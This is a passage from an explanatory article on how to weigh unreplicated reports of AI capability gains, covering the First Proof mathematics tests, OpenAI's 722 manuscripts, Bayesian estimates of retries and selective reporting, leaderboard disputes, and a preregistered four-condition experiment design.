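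The authors had tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, giving each system one attempt, and the systems struggled. These tests created a small risk of leaks, since Google kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. The authors said the set wasn't yet a benchmark because it had too few questions and no formal grading scheme.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten First Proof problems. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that at least five of the proofs, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, have a high chance of being correct. The company had also thought its proof of problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis.

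OpenAI disclosed how people had helped the model. Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented, and passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT. For some problems, they chose the best of several attempts. The model was also still being trained as it solved problems 9 and 10 early and the others later, so the five proofs came from different versions. OpenAI admitted that the process wasn't as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

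The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, a guest post on a mathematics blog, calls this help "strictly against the rules". But *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) says that the organisers enforced no rules and graded nothing in the first round. Either way, the five proofs are evidence of what OpenAI's staff and model could do together in about a week, not of how many problems the model would have solved alone.

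For the second round, in May and June 2026, the organisers ran every system themselves. They accepted only programs that called publicly available models, and each program had 24 hours to answer ten new problems without human help. They launched each program on a fresh rented computer and recorded its tokens. They labelled the answers with random animal names so that the two or three expert referees judging each one didn't know which system had written it. The people who contributed problems agreed not to work for AI companies during the project, although Anthropic and OpenAI had donated money to it.

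The four systems were three scaffolds built by university teams and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. For seven of the ten problems, the organisers judged at least one proof essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best system got six or seven problems basically right. Nature described the test as the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

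Two of the scaffolds relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, so the plain model's results are a baseline for them. Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that a scaffold can improve on its base model, but at a substantial cost. The plain model cost $117 for all ten problems. The UCLA scaffold cost $4,799, and ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich, cost $3,186 for the nine problems it answered.

On problem 3, a probability question, ProofCouncil's partial answer passed and the plain model's proof failed. But ProofCouncil cost $712 to run on that problem, and the plain model cost $16. For $712, the plain model could have been run about 44 times, although somebody would still have had to pick the best answer.

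The results may understate what the systems can do. Timeouts corrupted at least four of one scaffold's calls, and ProofCouncil produced no answer to problem 6 because of a technical fault. The organisers had also tried the candidate problems on several other models, and none solved any of the ten used in the test.

This procedure would not suit the six-question report, because the organisers also publish each system's code. They could waive that step for a secret method and keep the rest of the procedure. They planned a third round for August to October 2026, with a process similar to the second round's.

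### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not named or released. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, said that one of the proofs would have won a human an instant Fields Medal, as Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

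Some of the proofs are written in Lean, so outsiders can check them without using the model or trusting OpenAI. They still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and judge whether the result is new and important. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with Lean proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) gives a higher figure, about 42% of the main results, perhaps because OpenAI has been adding formal proofs since the release.

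The other proofs need expert readers, and many of the papers are over 100 pages long. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that the three came from a group without Lean proofs.

Even a perfect Lean proof doesn't show how somebody found it. The same file could come from one prompt and three hours of computing, or from a hundred attempts and a mathematician's hint. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who advises treating such claims "as unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

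OpenAI did disclose roughly how many problems it had tried, which it hadn't done in the summer, when its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results" from an unreleased model. OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

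The October figures still don't give a success rate. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but some families contain only progress towards a solution, which would lower the true rate. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it considered significant, so the rate could also be higher. The company hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve.

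The reported computing use is also incomplete. OpenAI says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but that figure doesn't include failures. If every problem took three hours, the whole evaluation would have taken 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family.

An independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families but no computing figures for individual problems. Engadget and International Business Times report that it also withheld the prompts, though thezvi quotes an instruction to resolve the problem even if it is "open". That instruction may have helped, much as Ma's hint helped GPT-5.5 Pro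 with the Erdős conjecture. Anyone could test its effect on a released model.

It is also unclear how many of the results needed the new model. Thezvi quotes a user who says his agents had solved some of the problems before the release, using models already available. OpenAI could let outsiders investigate this without releasing the model. A group such as First Proof could write new problems, send each one once to the unreleased model and once to GPT-6 Astra with the same prompt and budget, and publish every proof and failure.

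## How much to believe a report that cannot be rerun

Most informal reports never go through a sealed test, so readers have to judge the six-question report as it stands. They can roughly estimate the probability that the method works by using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs on new evidence.

### Three explanations for five out of six

The reader lists the possible explanations and gives each a prior, which is how likely it seemed before the result. They multiply each prior by the chance of five or more right answers if that explanation is true. They then divide each product by the sum of the products to get the posterior, which is how likely the explanation is after the result.

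| Explanation | Prior | Chance of five or more | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method raises the success rate to 80% | 5% | 0.66 | 0.033 | 13% |
| The method does nothing, but the author made up to ten attempts per question | 25% | 0.87 | 0.218 | 87% |
| Neither: Model A made one attempt per question, at its usual 20% | 70% | 0.0016 | 0.001 | under 1% |

Before the result, luck was the most likely explanation, at 70%, and the result almost rules it out. But the result doesn't help a reader choose between a real gain and retries, because either would usually produce a score this high. A reader who forgot about retries, and started with 5% on a real gain and 95% on luck, would now put the chance of a real gain at 96%.

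More questions under the same conditions don't help. If Model A had solved ten of twelve, the chance of a real gain would be about 11%. (These figures use the chance of scoring at least that well. With the chance of exactly that score, they would be 18% for five of six and 19% for ten of twelve.)

A credible record showing only one attempt per question would help much more. Suppose the author promised such a record before the test, so the reader starts with a 5% chance of a real gain, a 2% chance of retries that the record missed, and a 93% chance of neither. The same five successes would then raise the chance of a real gain to about 63%.

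The priors are illustrative, not measurements. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Prior: real gain | Prior: retries | Prior: neither | Posterior: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 74% | 3% |
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 7% |
| 5% | 25% | 70% | 13% |
| 20% | 25% | 55% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% | 42% |
| 5% | 2% | 93% | 63% |
| 20% | 2% | 78% | 88% |

If the method gave Model A tools or a lasting memory, a reader could reasonably start by giving the report about a 20% chance of being right, since such changes have produced large gains before. For a method that only rewords the prompt, even 5% may be too high. Published methods can also fall short when retested, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found with reasoning models.

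The three explanations also leave out the possibility that the questions were easy. If the reader thinks there was a 20% chance that the author picked questions Model A could solve half the time without the method, and takes that 20% from "neither", the 63% falls to about 45%. Running Model A on the same questions without the method can rule this out, which a record of attempts can't do.

### When stronger evidence makes readers more suspicious

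The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a similar problem in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory*. In an experiment published in 1954, Gloria Stewart tried to guess cards by telepathy, with a 20% chance of getting each one right by luck. She reportedly guessed 9,410 of 37,100 correctly. That is nearly 26 standard deviations above the 7,420 expected by chance, so luck can't explain it.

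Jaynes still didn't believe in her telepathy. Mistakes in the records, a hidden mirror, leaving out her bad days or fraud could all have produced the same figures, and he considered each more likely than telepathy. A more extreme score would only have strengthened his belief that something had gone wrong with the experiment.

This reasoning can also lead people to reject something true, as Jaynes learned from his own work. He and a colleague developed a better way to measure frequencies in noisy signals. He thought people would have believed a claim of 50% improvement immediately. The real improvement was many times larger, and at first they didn't believe it. He and his colleague convinced the doubters by giving away their programs, so anyone could try the method on their own data.

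A better prompt is much less surprising than telepathy, so a prior of 5% is not absurdly low or high. But the six-question report faces a problem similar to Jaynes's. A score of six out of six wouldn't persuade a careful reader who suspects retries, but letting that reader choose the next questions might.

### Many people try prompts and few post

Many people try prompts, and they post the striking results. The calculation so far leaves out this selection, as if the report were the only one of its kind.

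Suppose 1,000 people each test a different prompt on six questions, making one honest attempt at each question, and post only if Model A solves at least five. If 50 of the prompts raise Model A's success rate to 80%, about 33 of those 50 people will post, along with one or two of the 950 whose prompts do nothing. Nearly all the posts will be right. But if only one of the 1,000 prompts works, we should expect an average of 0.66 correct posts and 1.6 lucky ones, so only 29% will be right. If the questions are also a little easier, so that Model A solves 30% of them without help, only about 6% of the posts will be right.

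The answer therefore depends on how many of the prompts people try actually work. Readers can't learn this from the posts, because every post reports a success.

Selective posting also exaggerates real gains. If a prompt raises the success rate to 50%, 11% of the people who test it six times will get five or six right answers. If only they post, the average score they report will be 86%.

The best-documented dispute about selective reporting in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The votes determine each model's score on a public leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many private versions of a model there and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked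 for Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

To measure the advantage, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059.

LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It also rejected the claim that private testing could add 100 points, because that figure came from a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the spread of scores. LMArena estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

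I think LMArena is right about the 100 points. Singh and colleagues also give inconsistent results for the simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another. But LMArena doesn't answer the objection by pointing to the overlapping margins. If noise alone can separate two identical models by 17 points, a company that keeps the higher score benefits from it. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) complained that LMArena's first replies avoided this point, and asked for a footnote giving the number of versions a company had tested and all their scores.

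LMArena's point about new votes matters more for small experiments. A leaderboard keeps collecting new data, which removes the advantage of a lucky start, but a forum post with six questions usually gets no more data unless somebody reruns the test.

When nobody knows how many tests went unreported, a reader can still ask how many it would take to undermine a result. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) does this for the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by benchmark score. In 391 of 394 comparisons between models next to each other in the ranking, the lead wasn't statistically significant even assuming no hidden versions. The top model's lead would have survived 13 to 17 hidden versions under the paper's simpler assumptions, but not 27.

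For the six-question report, a rough estimate depends on how often Model A solves such questions without help. If it solves 20% of them, 33 unreported tests of useless prompts would raise the chance of at least one score like this above 5%. If it solves 30%, five tests would be enough. Yang and Chen add that similar versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 of them may count as only 5 to 19 independent tries. When different people try similar prompts on the same model, their tries are probably not fully independent either.

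Selective reporting needn't be dishonest. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined models that convert text into numbers for tasks such as search, and found that most had published scores above the median for a range of plausible prompts. This can happen when a developer reports the score from the prompt that worked best during development. The prompt is only one of many choices. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that the options for the prompt, model, settings, retries and scoring rule multiply. Three reasonable options for each would give 243 versions of the experiment to choose from.

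Carro, Burnell and colleagues say in *PREP-Eval* that recent reports from leading developers give very little information about whether the developers tested a model on other benchmarks and left out the results. They recommend pre-registering evaluations and explaining any departures from the plan. The AI Security Institute has its researchers report negative as well as positive results internally, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. Forum users could likewise reply to a post with their own scores, including disappointing ones.

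### What to ask the author for

Professional reports are often incomplete, so an incomplete report isn't a sign of dishonesty. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. Of the pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases, though some of those differences could be due to chance.

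Each gap limits what a report can support, but many are cheap to repair.

| Missing item | What the report can still support | Cheapest repair |
|---|---|---|
| How the author chose the questions | Model A solved these five questions | The source of the questions, the rule for choosing them and any that the author dropped |
| A run without the method | The whole system solved the questions | One plain run of each question, with the same budget |
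| Number of attempts | Model A can sometimes produce a right answer | The full chat history or the service's usage log |
| Time, tools and human help | The author and Model A solved the questions together | A list of the tools and every message the author sent |
| Blind grading | The author considers five answers correct | The six answers and the answer key, for a stranger to mark |
| The model's name | Some model solved the questions | The exact version, given privately to one outsider if necessary |
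| The method | Some unknown procedure produced the answers | A watched run on a few questions that a reader supplies |
| Failed prompts | This was the best result the author chose to report | The number of prompts tried, with their scores |

For the six-question report, I would ask for the chat history first. The author could export it in a few minutes, and if it convincingly showed one attempt per question, the chance of a real gain would rise from about 13% to about 63%. A selection of chats wouldn't be enough, since the author could have left out the failures.

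If an author refuses every easy way to support the report, such as sharing the old chats or answering questions, readers have some reason to doubt it more. Perhaps they should not doubt it much more, since old chats may contain private material and some people don't reply to strangers.

### The cost of being wrong

Someone who dismisses a true report will underestimate the model. The AI Security Institute calls avoiding such underestimates a "key priority" when the ability could be dangerous. The mistake matters less in ordinary use, where someone may pay for a larger model when a better prompt would have been enough.

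Someone who accepts a false report may waste money, alarm people or start research on an effect that doesn't exist. In safety testing, accepting a false report can also lead testers to underestimate a model, just as ignoring a true one can, if an impressive post persuades them to replace a good elicitation method with a useless one.

A 13% chance of a real gain is too low to announce a discovery, but it can be high enough to justify a test. Suppose a watched rerun costs $200, and the author's method gets one attempt at each of six new questions and passes if it solves at least four. A method with a true success rate of 80% would pass 90% of the time, and a useless one with a rate of 20% would pass 1.7% of the time. A pass would raise the chance of a real gain from 13% to about 89%, and a failure would lower it to about 1.5%.

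A safety team that reran 100 reports like this one would spend $20,000 and confirm about 12 real gains, at about $1,700 each. One or two useless methods would also pass. The reruns are worthwhile if finding a real gain is worth more than $1,700, as it could easily be for a team testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks. A hobbyist who wants slightly better answers should probably wait for someone else to rerun the experiment. A sceptic who thinks a reported gain has only a 3% chance of being real would expect to spend about $7,400 to find each one, which a safety team might still accept.

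Actions that risk a larger loss need a higher probability. At 13%, acting as if the report were true makes sense only if the gain from being right is at least 6.7 times the loss from being wrong. Few public warnings or policy changes would meet that standard when the alternative is a $200 test.

### Wording a verdict

Six questions are enough to make luck a poor explanation for Model A's result, if they were as hard as the benchmark's. But retries could explain the whole result, so it doesn't establish that the benchmark badly understates Model A. The calculation also can't support accusing the author of retrying. Yang and Chen are similarly careful in their audit. They never label a claim refuted, and they say that their verdicts don't show whether any company tested versions in secret.

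A fair verdict changes with the evidence:

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The report as published | "Luck is unlikely to explain five out of six, but undisclosed retries could. I'd put the chance of a real gain at about one in eight, and I'd like to see the chat history." |
| A credible record of one attempt per question | "Retries probably don't explain the result. There may well be a real gain, but the questions could have been easier than the benchmark's." |
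| The same record, and a plain run that solved one of the six | "The method seems to help Model A on these questions. We don't know yet whether it helps on others." |
| A watched rerun that solved one of six new questions | "The method didn't come close to its reported success rate on new questions. The original five answers may still be correct." |

The "one in eight" in the first verdict depends on the priors, so anyone who quotes it should also state the priors. A reader who thinks hidden retries are rarer than the priors assume can then work out their own figure.

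## Running the test that would settle it

A watched rerun on six new questions could show whether the method's success was a fluke, but not why the method works or exactly how much it helps. A small team can investigate both with about 40 questions, four conditions and a plan written in advance. If the author still won't publish the method, the team can use the same design in a sealed test.

### The four conditions

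The team gives the same model every question under four conditions. The token counts are the ones used earlier for the six-question report.

| Condition | What the model gets | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, one reply | The question and an ordinary request to answer it | 20,000 |
| Plain, full budget | The same prompt ten times; the most common answer counts | 200,000 |
| Sham, full budget | A procedure as long as the method, without its special ingredient | 200,000 |
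| Method, full budget | The method under test | 200,000 |

Three subtractions then divide up the total gain:

- Plain with the full budget minus plain with one reply gives the effect of the budget.
- Sham minus plain with the full budget gives the effect of elaborateness.
- Method minus sham gives the effect of the method's special ingredient.

Someone who compares the method only with a single plain reply measures all three together, and will usually credit the total to the ingredient.

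The sham should copy the method's structure, including the number of steps and calls to the model. All the full-budget conditions should have the same tools, unless the author claims that a particular tool makes the method work. In that case, only the method should get that tool.

The elaborateness comparison is the least reliable of the three, because voting uses its 200,000 tokens on ten separate replies and the sham uses them on one long procedure. If voting suits the questions poorly, the sham will look better than it should. The comparison between the method and the sham is the most reliable, because both use their tokens in the same way.

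### How many questions

The number of questions the test needs depends mostly on the size of the gain it is meant to detect. It also depends on two conventions, a 5% significance level and 80% power. At the 5% level, a method with no effect will appear to make a difference in one test out of 20. With 80% power, a test will detect a real gain of the stated size four times out of five.

If each condition gets its own questions and the model answers each once, a standard formula gives the number needed per condition:

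n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. For a rise from 20% to 50%, the formula gives (1.32 + 0.54)² / 0.09, or about 39 questions.

| Rise in success rate | Questions per condition |
|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 10 |
| 20% to 50% | 39 |
| 20% to 40% | 82 |
| 20% to 30% | 293 |
| 20% to 25% | 1,093 |

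Claims of large gains therefore take few questions to test. The six-question report claims a rise from 20% to 83%, and about ten questions per condition would usually be enough to detect a gain that large. Detecting a gain of five points would take over a thousand.

The gain over the sham may be much smaller than the gain over a single plain reply, and a smaller gain takes more questions to detect. If the sham solves 35% of the questions and the method solves 50%, the formula gives 170 questions per condition.

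Using the same questions in every condition, called pairing, means fewer questions to write. Four separate groups of 39 would take 156 questions, while about 40 paired questions can serve all four conditions. Pairing also cancels out differences in difficulty between questions. How much this reduces the number of questions needed depends on how often the method fails a question that the baseline solves.

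| How the two conditions' results are related | Questions for 20% to 50% | Questions for 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| The method solves everything the baseline solves | 24 | 77 |
| The method loses 5% of the questions to the baseline | 33 | 155 |
| The results are unrelated | 42 | 296 |

When the two results for each question are unrelated, a paired comparison needs as many questions as each group in an unpaired comparison, but the team still writes one set instead of two. These figures assume one run per question, and repeated runs lower them further.

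### The protocol

1. State the claim and the smallest gain that would matter. For the six-question report, the claim could be that the method raises Model A's success rate on new questions by at least 15 percentage points over a sham with the same budget. The 15 points are a judgement about what would make the extra trouble worthwhile. The team should also name the one comparison that will decide the matter, because three independent comparisons of a useless method would give a 14% chance of at least one false alarm.

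2. Pilot the experiment on five to ten questions, then discard them. The pilot shows how many tokens the method uses and whether anything is broken, such as replies that get cut off or a rubric that two graders read differently. It is too small to show whether the method works. The questions have to go because the team will have adjusted its prompts and rubric to them.

3. Pre-register the plan in a repository that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework. The file should contain the prompts, the exact model version, the budget, the rule for choosing questions, the number of runs, the rubric, the analysis and what happens if a run crashes. It can stay private until the results are out.

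4. Collect the held-out questions after that date, preferably from someone who hasn't seen the method. They should vary in difficulty, because a question that every condition solves, or that none does, can't help to separate the conditions.

5. Randomise the run order. The team lists every run in all four conditions and shuffles the list. If it ran the baseline on Monday and the method on Friday, an update to the model on Wednesday could look like a gain.

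6. Run everything on the list, each time in a new conversation with the service's memory turned off. The team keeps every prompt and reply, and doesn't stop early because the results look good.

7. Grade the answers blind.

8. Carry out the planned analysis first. Other comparisons are welcome, but the write-up should label them as exploratory.

9. Publish everything, including failed and crashed runs and any departures from the plan. Canada's innovation department gives a sensible standard in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, which asks for enough detail for readers to understand and trust a result.

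This protocol assumes the method is finished. A team still improving its prompt needs separate questions to practise on. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests a rule of thumb: an exploratory set of two to five questions, a tuning set of 70–80% and a final set of 20–30%. It adds that the absolute size of the sets matters more than the percentages. With 50 questions, this split would leave only 10 to 15 for the final test, too few to detect anything but a very large gain. A small team with one finished prompt should put nearly all its questions in the final set.

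According to the guide, the same model can also differ materially in capability between providers, for example because one has compressed it. All four conditions should therefore use the same provider, named in the log. Repeated runs are still necessary at temperature zero, because answers can vary for reasons such as how the provider batches requests.

### An example with 800 runs

Suppose a team runs this experiment on Model A with 40 questions and five runs per question in each of the four conditions, for a total of 800 runs. A run means one submitted answer, so the ten replies in a full-budget plain run count as a single run. The results below are invented.

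| Condition | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, one reply | 40 of 200 | 20% |
| Plain, full budget | 62 of 200 | 31% |
| Sham, full budget | 66 of 200 | 33% |
| Method, full budget | 100 of 200 | 50% |

The total gain is 30 points. The budget accounts for 11 of them, elaborateness for 2 and the special ingredient for 17.

To find out how certain the 17 points are, the team subtracts the sham's number of successful runs from the method's for each question.

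| Method's successes minus sham's, out of five | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| −1 | 5 |
| 0 | 17 |
| +1 | 4 |
| +2 | 10 |
| +3 | 2 |
| +4 | 1 |
| +5 | 1 |

The average difference is 0.85 runs out of five, or the same 17 points. The 40 differences have a standard deviation of 1.42 runs, which, divided by √40, gives a standard error of 0.225 runs, or 4.5 points. With 40 questions, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.02 standard errors, or about 8 to 26 points.

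The same calculation gives an interval for each part of the gain.

| Part of the gain | Size | 95% interval | Questions better, worse, equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 11 points | 5 to 17 | 14, 2, 24 |
| Elaborateness | 2 points | −5 to 9 | 12, 10, 18 |
| Special ingredient | 17 points | 8 to 26 | 18, 5, 17 |

The sign test agrees about the ingredient, since a split of 18 to 5 has a p-value of 1.1%.

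The ingredient almost certainly helps on questions like these. But the team said a gain had to reach 15 points to matter, and the interval includes gains as small as 8, so the result doesn't establish that the gain is large enough. The team should report both findings, since 8 points might be enough for a reader with a less demanding use.

Without pairing, the result would have been unclear. If the sham and the method had been tested on separate sets of 40 questions, with the same spread of success rates, the interval would have run from just below zero to 34 points.

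Running each question five times also helped. With one run each, the standard error would have been about 8 points instead of 4.5. Adding questions would now help more than adding runs. Ten runs per question would lower the standard error to about 3.8 points, while 80 questions with five runs each would lower it to about 3.2 with the same total number of runs.

### What it would cost

The 200 single replies use 4 million tokens and the 600 full-budget runs use 120 million. At $10 per million tokens, the whole experiment costs $1,240.

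Prices vary widely, so the team should calculate its own figure. One small model in Fort's April 2026 test of software flaws cost $0.11 per million tokens. At that price, the team's bill would be about $14. GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 per research-level mathematics problem in First Proof's second round. At that price, the 600 full-budget runs would cost about $7,000. The token estimate excludes charges for reading long prompts and running tools.

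Human work can easily cost more than running the model. Grading is almost free if a program can mark the final answers, but a person who needs two minutes per answer will take about 27 hours to grade 800, and a second grader doubles that. Somebody also has to write about 50 questions, including those for the pilot.

A team that can't afford all this should reduce the number of runs per question before dropping any of the conditions. Doing two runs per question instead of five would cut the model bill by 60%. Dropping the sham condition would save about a third, but then the team couldn't tell whether the special ingredient did anything.

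### Three other results

The first two rows below show other ways the same experiment could have come out. The third repeats the result above, and the last two show follow-ups with new questions and a second model.

| Result | Plain, one reply | Plain, full budget | Sham | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the budget matters | 20% | 48% | 49% | 50% |
| The sham does as well as the method | 20% | 31% | 49% | 50% |
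| The method wins | 20% | 31% | 33% | 50% |
| Same model, another writer's questions | not run | not run | 31% | 47% |
| A second model, the original questions | not run | not run | 46% | 60% |

If only the budget matters, the author was right that Model A can do much better than its benchmark score suggests, but the prompt adds almost nothing. Asking the plain question ten times and taking the most common answer gives nearly the same improvement. Most of the difference comes from the benchmark's limit of one reply.

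If the sham does as well as the long procedure, the procedure may still be useful even though the author's explanation for it is wrong. Perhaps any list of steps makes the model work through the question more carefully. The team should also reread the sham, because advice that seems irrelevant can contain something useful, such as an instruction to read the question twice. The team could then remove parts of the sham one at a time to see which ones help.

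In both cases, the method scores one point higher than the sham. If the uncertainty were the same as before, the interval would run from about −8 to 10 points. That excludes the 15-point gain the team was looking for, but not a gain of 5 points. The team should report this instead of claiming that the ingredient has no effect.

If the method wins, the next step is to test whether the result holds for other questions and models. The 40 questions were new to the author, but they came from one source and may share its patterns. Repeating the test with a second writer's questions checks for that, and repeating it with a second model checks whether the method depends on quirks of Model A. Each follow-up needs only the sham and the method, so it takes 400 runs and 80 million tokens, which costs $800 at $10 per million.

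In the table, the gain over the sham is 16 points on the second writer's questions and 14 on the second model. Together with the original 17-point gain, these results would be good evidence that the method has some general use. If the gain had disappeared on the second model, the original result would still be valid, but the author should claim only that the method helps Model A.

### Two longer checklists

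Published protocols are more demanding than this. PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, has six phases: goals, evaluation design, project plan, data collection, data analysis, and conclusions and review. Evaluators file a pre-registration at the end of the third phase and a final report at the end of the sixth. Carro and colleagues call these two documents the "desirable minimum".

PREP-Eval answers two common complaints about pre-registration, that it takes too much work at the start and that it prevents exploration. The early work can reveal that an experiment is too small before anyone pays to run it. Carro and colleagues also let a team change its plan in any way it explains, so readers can tell which decisions came before the data.

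They also discuss people who run a study first and "pre-register" it afterwards. They suggest having reviewers comment on the plan and ask for changes, which would be hard to make if the study were already finished. A small team can get similar protection by having an outsider write the questions after the registration date.

The full user guide contains 38 task lists, 18 of them for the first phase. The tasks include mapping stakeholders, agreeing on a glossary, listing legal and financial constraints, and preparing a contingency plan for each risk. This planning makes sense for an audit or for a company deciding whether to deploy a product. One of the worked examples applies the protocol to an earlier study in which human annotators labeled 20,000 statements.

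Two people testing a prompt can skip most of the first phase, but they still need a stated goal, a measure of success, a planned analysis, a pilot and the two registrations. Carro and colleagues say PREP-Eval is particularly valuable for small and medium-sized teams, but concede that it takes more resources than other approaches and doesn't suit very short timelines or purely exploratory work. Most forum posts about prompts begin as exploratory work, so the protocol is more useful for the follow-up than for the first attempt.

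The elicitation checklist of the UK AI Security Institute is closer to the subject, because the institute wrote it for experiments that try to get more out of a model. According to the institute's summary, it covers three areas:

- Scientific rigour: choose an appropriate baseline and a specific type of analysis, run a pilot, and keep test data out of the material used for tuning.
- Sharing knowledge: report results in a consistent format.
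- Craft: find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help.

Trying every prompting technique makes sense for an institute that wants to find the most a model can do. That is too much work for a small team, which needs to try only the method and its controls.

The team has to fix egregious failures in all four conditions. Suppose a marking program rejects plain answers because they lack a final line in the right format, while the method's prompt asks for one. The method would then score higher because of a formatting error. Reading ten failed answers from each condition during the pilot would probably catch this.

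The institute's summary doesn't mention sham controls or equal budgets. Someone who followed only the summary could find a gain without learning what caused it. Finding the gain may be enough for a safety team estimating what an attacker could achieve.

The International Network leaves open which good practices an evaluator with limited resources should put first. To test a claim that a method beats the plain model, an evaluator could reasonably start with the full-budget baseline, then add new questions, blind grading and the sham, in that order. The first three protect against the largest errors described so far. The sham matters most when the author claims to know why the method works.

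### A pilot that asked for predictions

A small study can be useful without settling anything if its authors say what it lacks. *Numberwang* (eggsyntax and ncase, January 2025), a LessWrong post, tested whether language models could do a very simple kind of research. The model received three lists of whole numbers that followed a hidden rule, such as "there are no repeated numbers in the list". It could then propose five lists per round, for up to 19 rounds, and find out which ones followed the rule before giving its final answer.

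The pre-registered pilot tested eleven models on ten rules, sampled across the range of difficulty from 60 candidates. Each model had one conversation per rule. On average the models found 11% of the rules. Four found none, five found one, OpenAI's o1-preview found three and Claude 3.6 Sonnet found four. Those models are now old, and Louapre (2026) tested 12 newer ones on a similar card game in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, so the pilot's design is now more useful than its scores.

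The post calls its results ambiguous for several reasons. The sample was small, and each model had only one try at each rule. On average, two of a model's ten conversations failed because of errors such as unreadable output. The authors hadn't tried scaffolds, further training or automatic prompt improvement, partly because they didn't want to advance abilities they found worrying. They also published four informal games they had played against each other, but warned readers not to treat these as an official human baseline.

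They were equally open about the winner, Claude. It had found five rules at first, but they had accidentally left some example lists out of the last two tasks. When they reran those tasks for every model, Claude dropped to four. Two further reruns each gave three. They had also developed the prompt mostly on Claude, which may have favoured it.

The pilot still had a weakness in its grading, because the highest-scoring model, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, also judged whether each final answer matched the hidden rule. The researchers told it to be fairly lenient and took the majority of three verdicts, and they admit that a few errors probably remain. Four rules out of ten is also weak evidence by itself, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 74%.

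*Numberwang* then described the main experiment, which would replace the number rules with small invented worlds. A world might contain objects called zorples, whose "zibblosity" doubles when somebody "splorficates" them. The model would have to discover such laws by experiment. A program would generate the names and laws at random, so the model couldn't have memorised them from its training data.

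Before running the experiment, the researchers asked readers to what extent they thought language models were capable of general reasoning, and what result they expected. They also asked readers whether a different result would change their minds and, if not, how to improve the experiment so that it would.

Before anybody pays for 800 runs, the six-question report's author and a sceptic could each say what result they expect and how they would interpret it. The author might predict that the method will beat the sham by 30 points, and the sceptic might predict a difference under 5. If the sceptic wouldn't be convinced even by a 30-point win, because the questions might have leaked, the team can find a new source of questions first. If the author would take a loss to show only that the team used the method badly, he or she can check the team's set-up during the pilot and approve it in writing.
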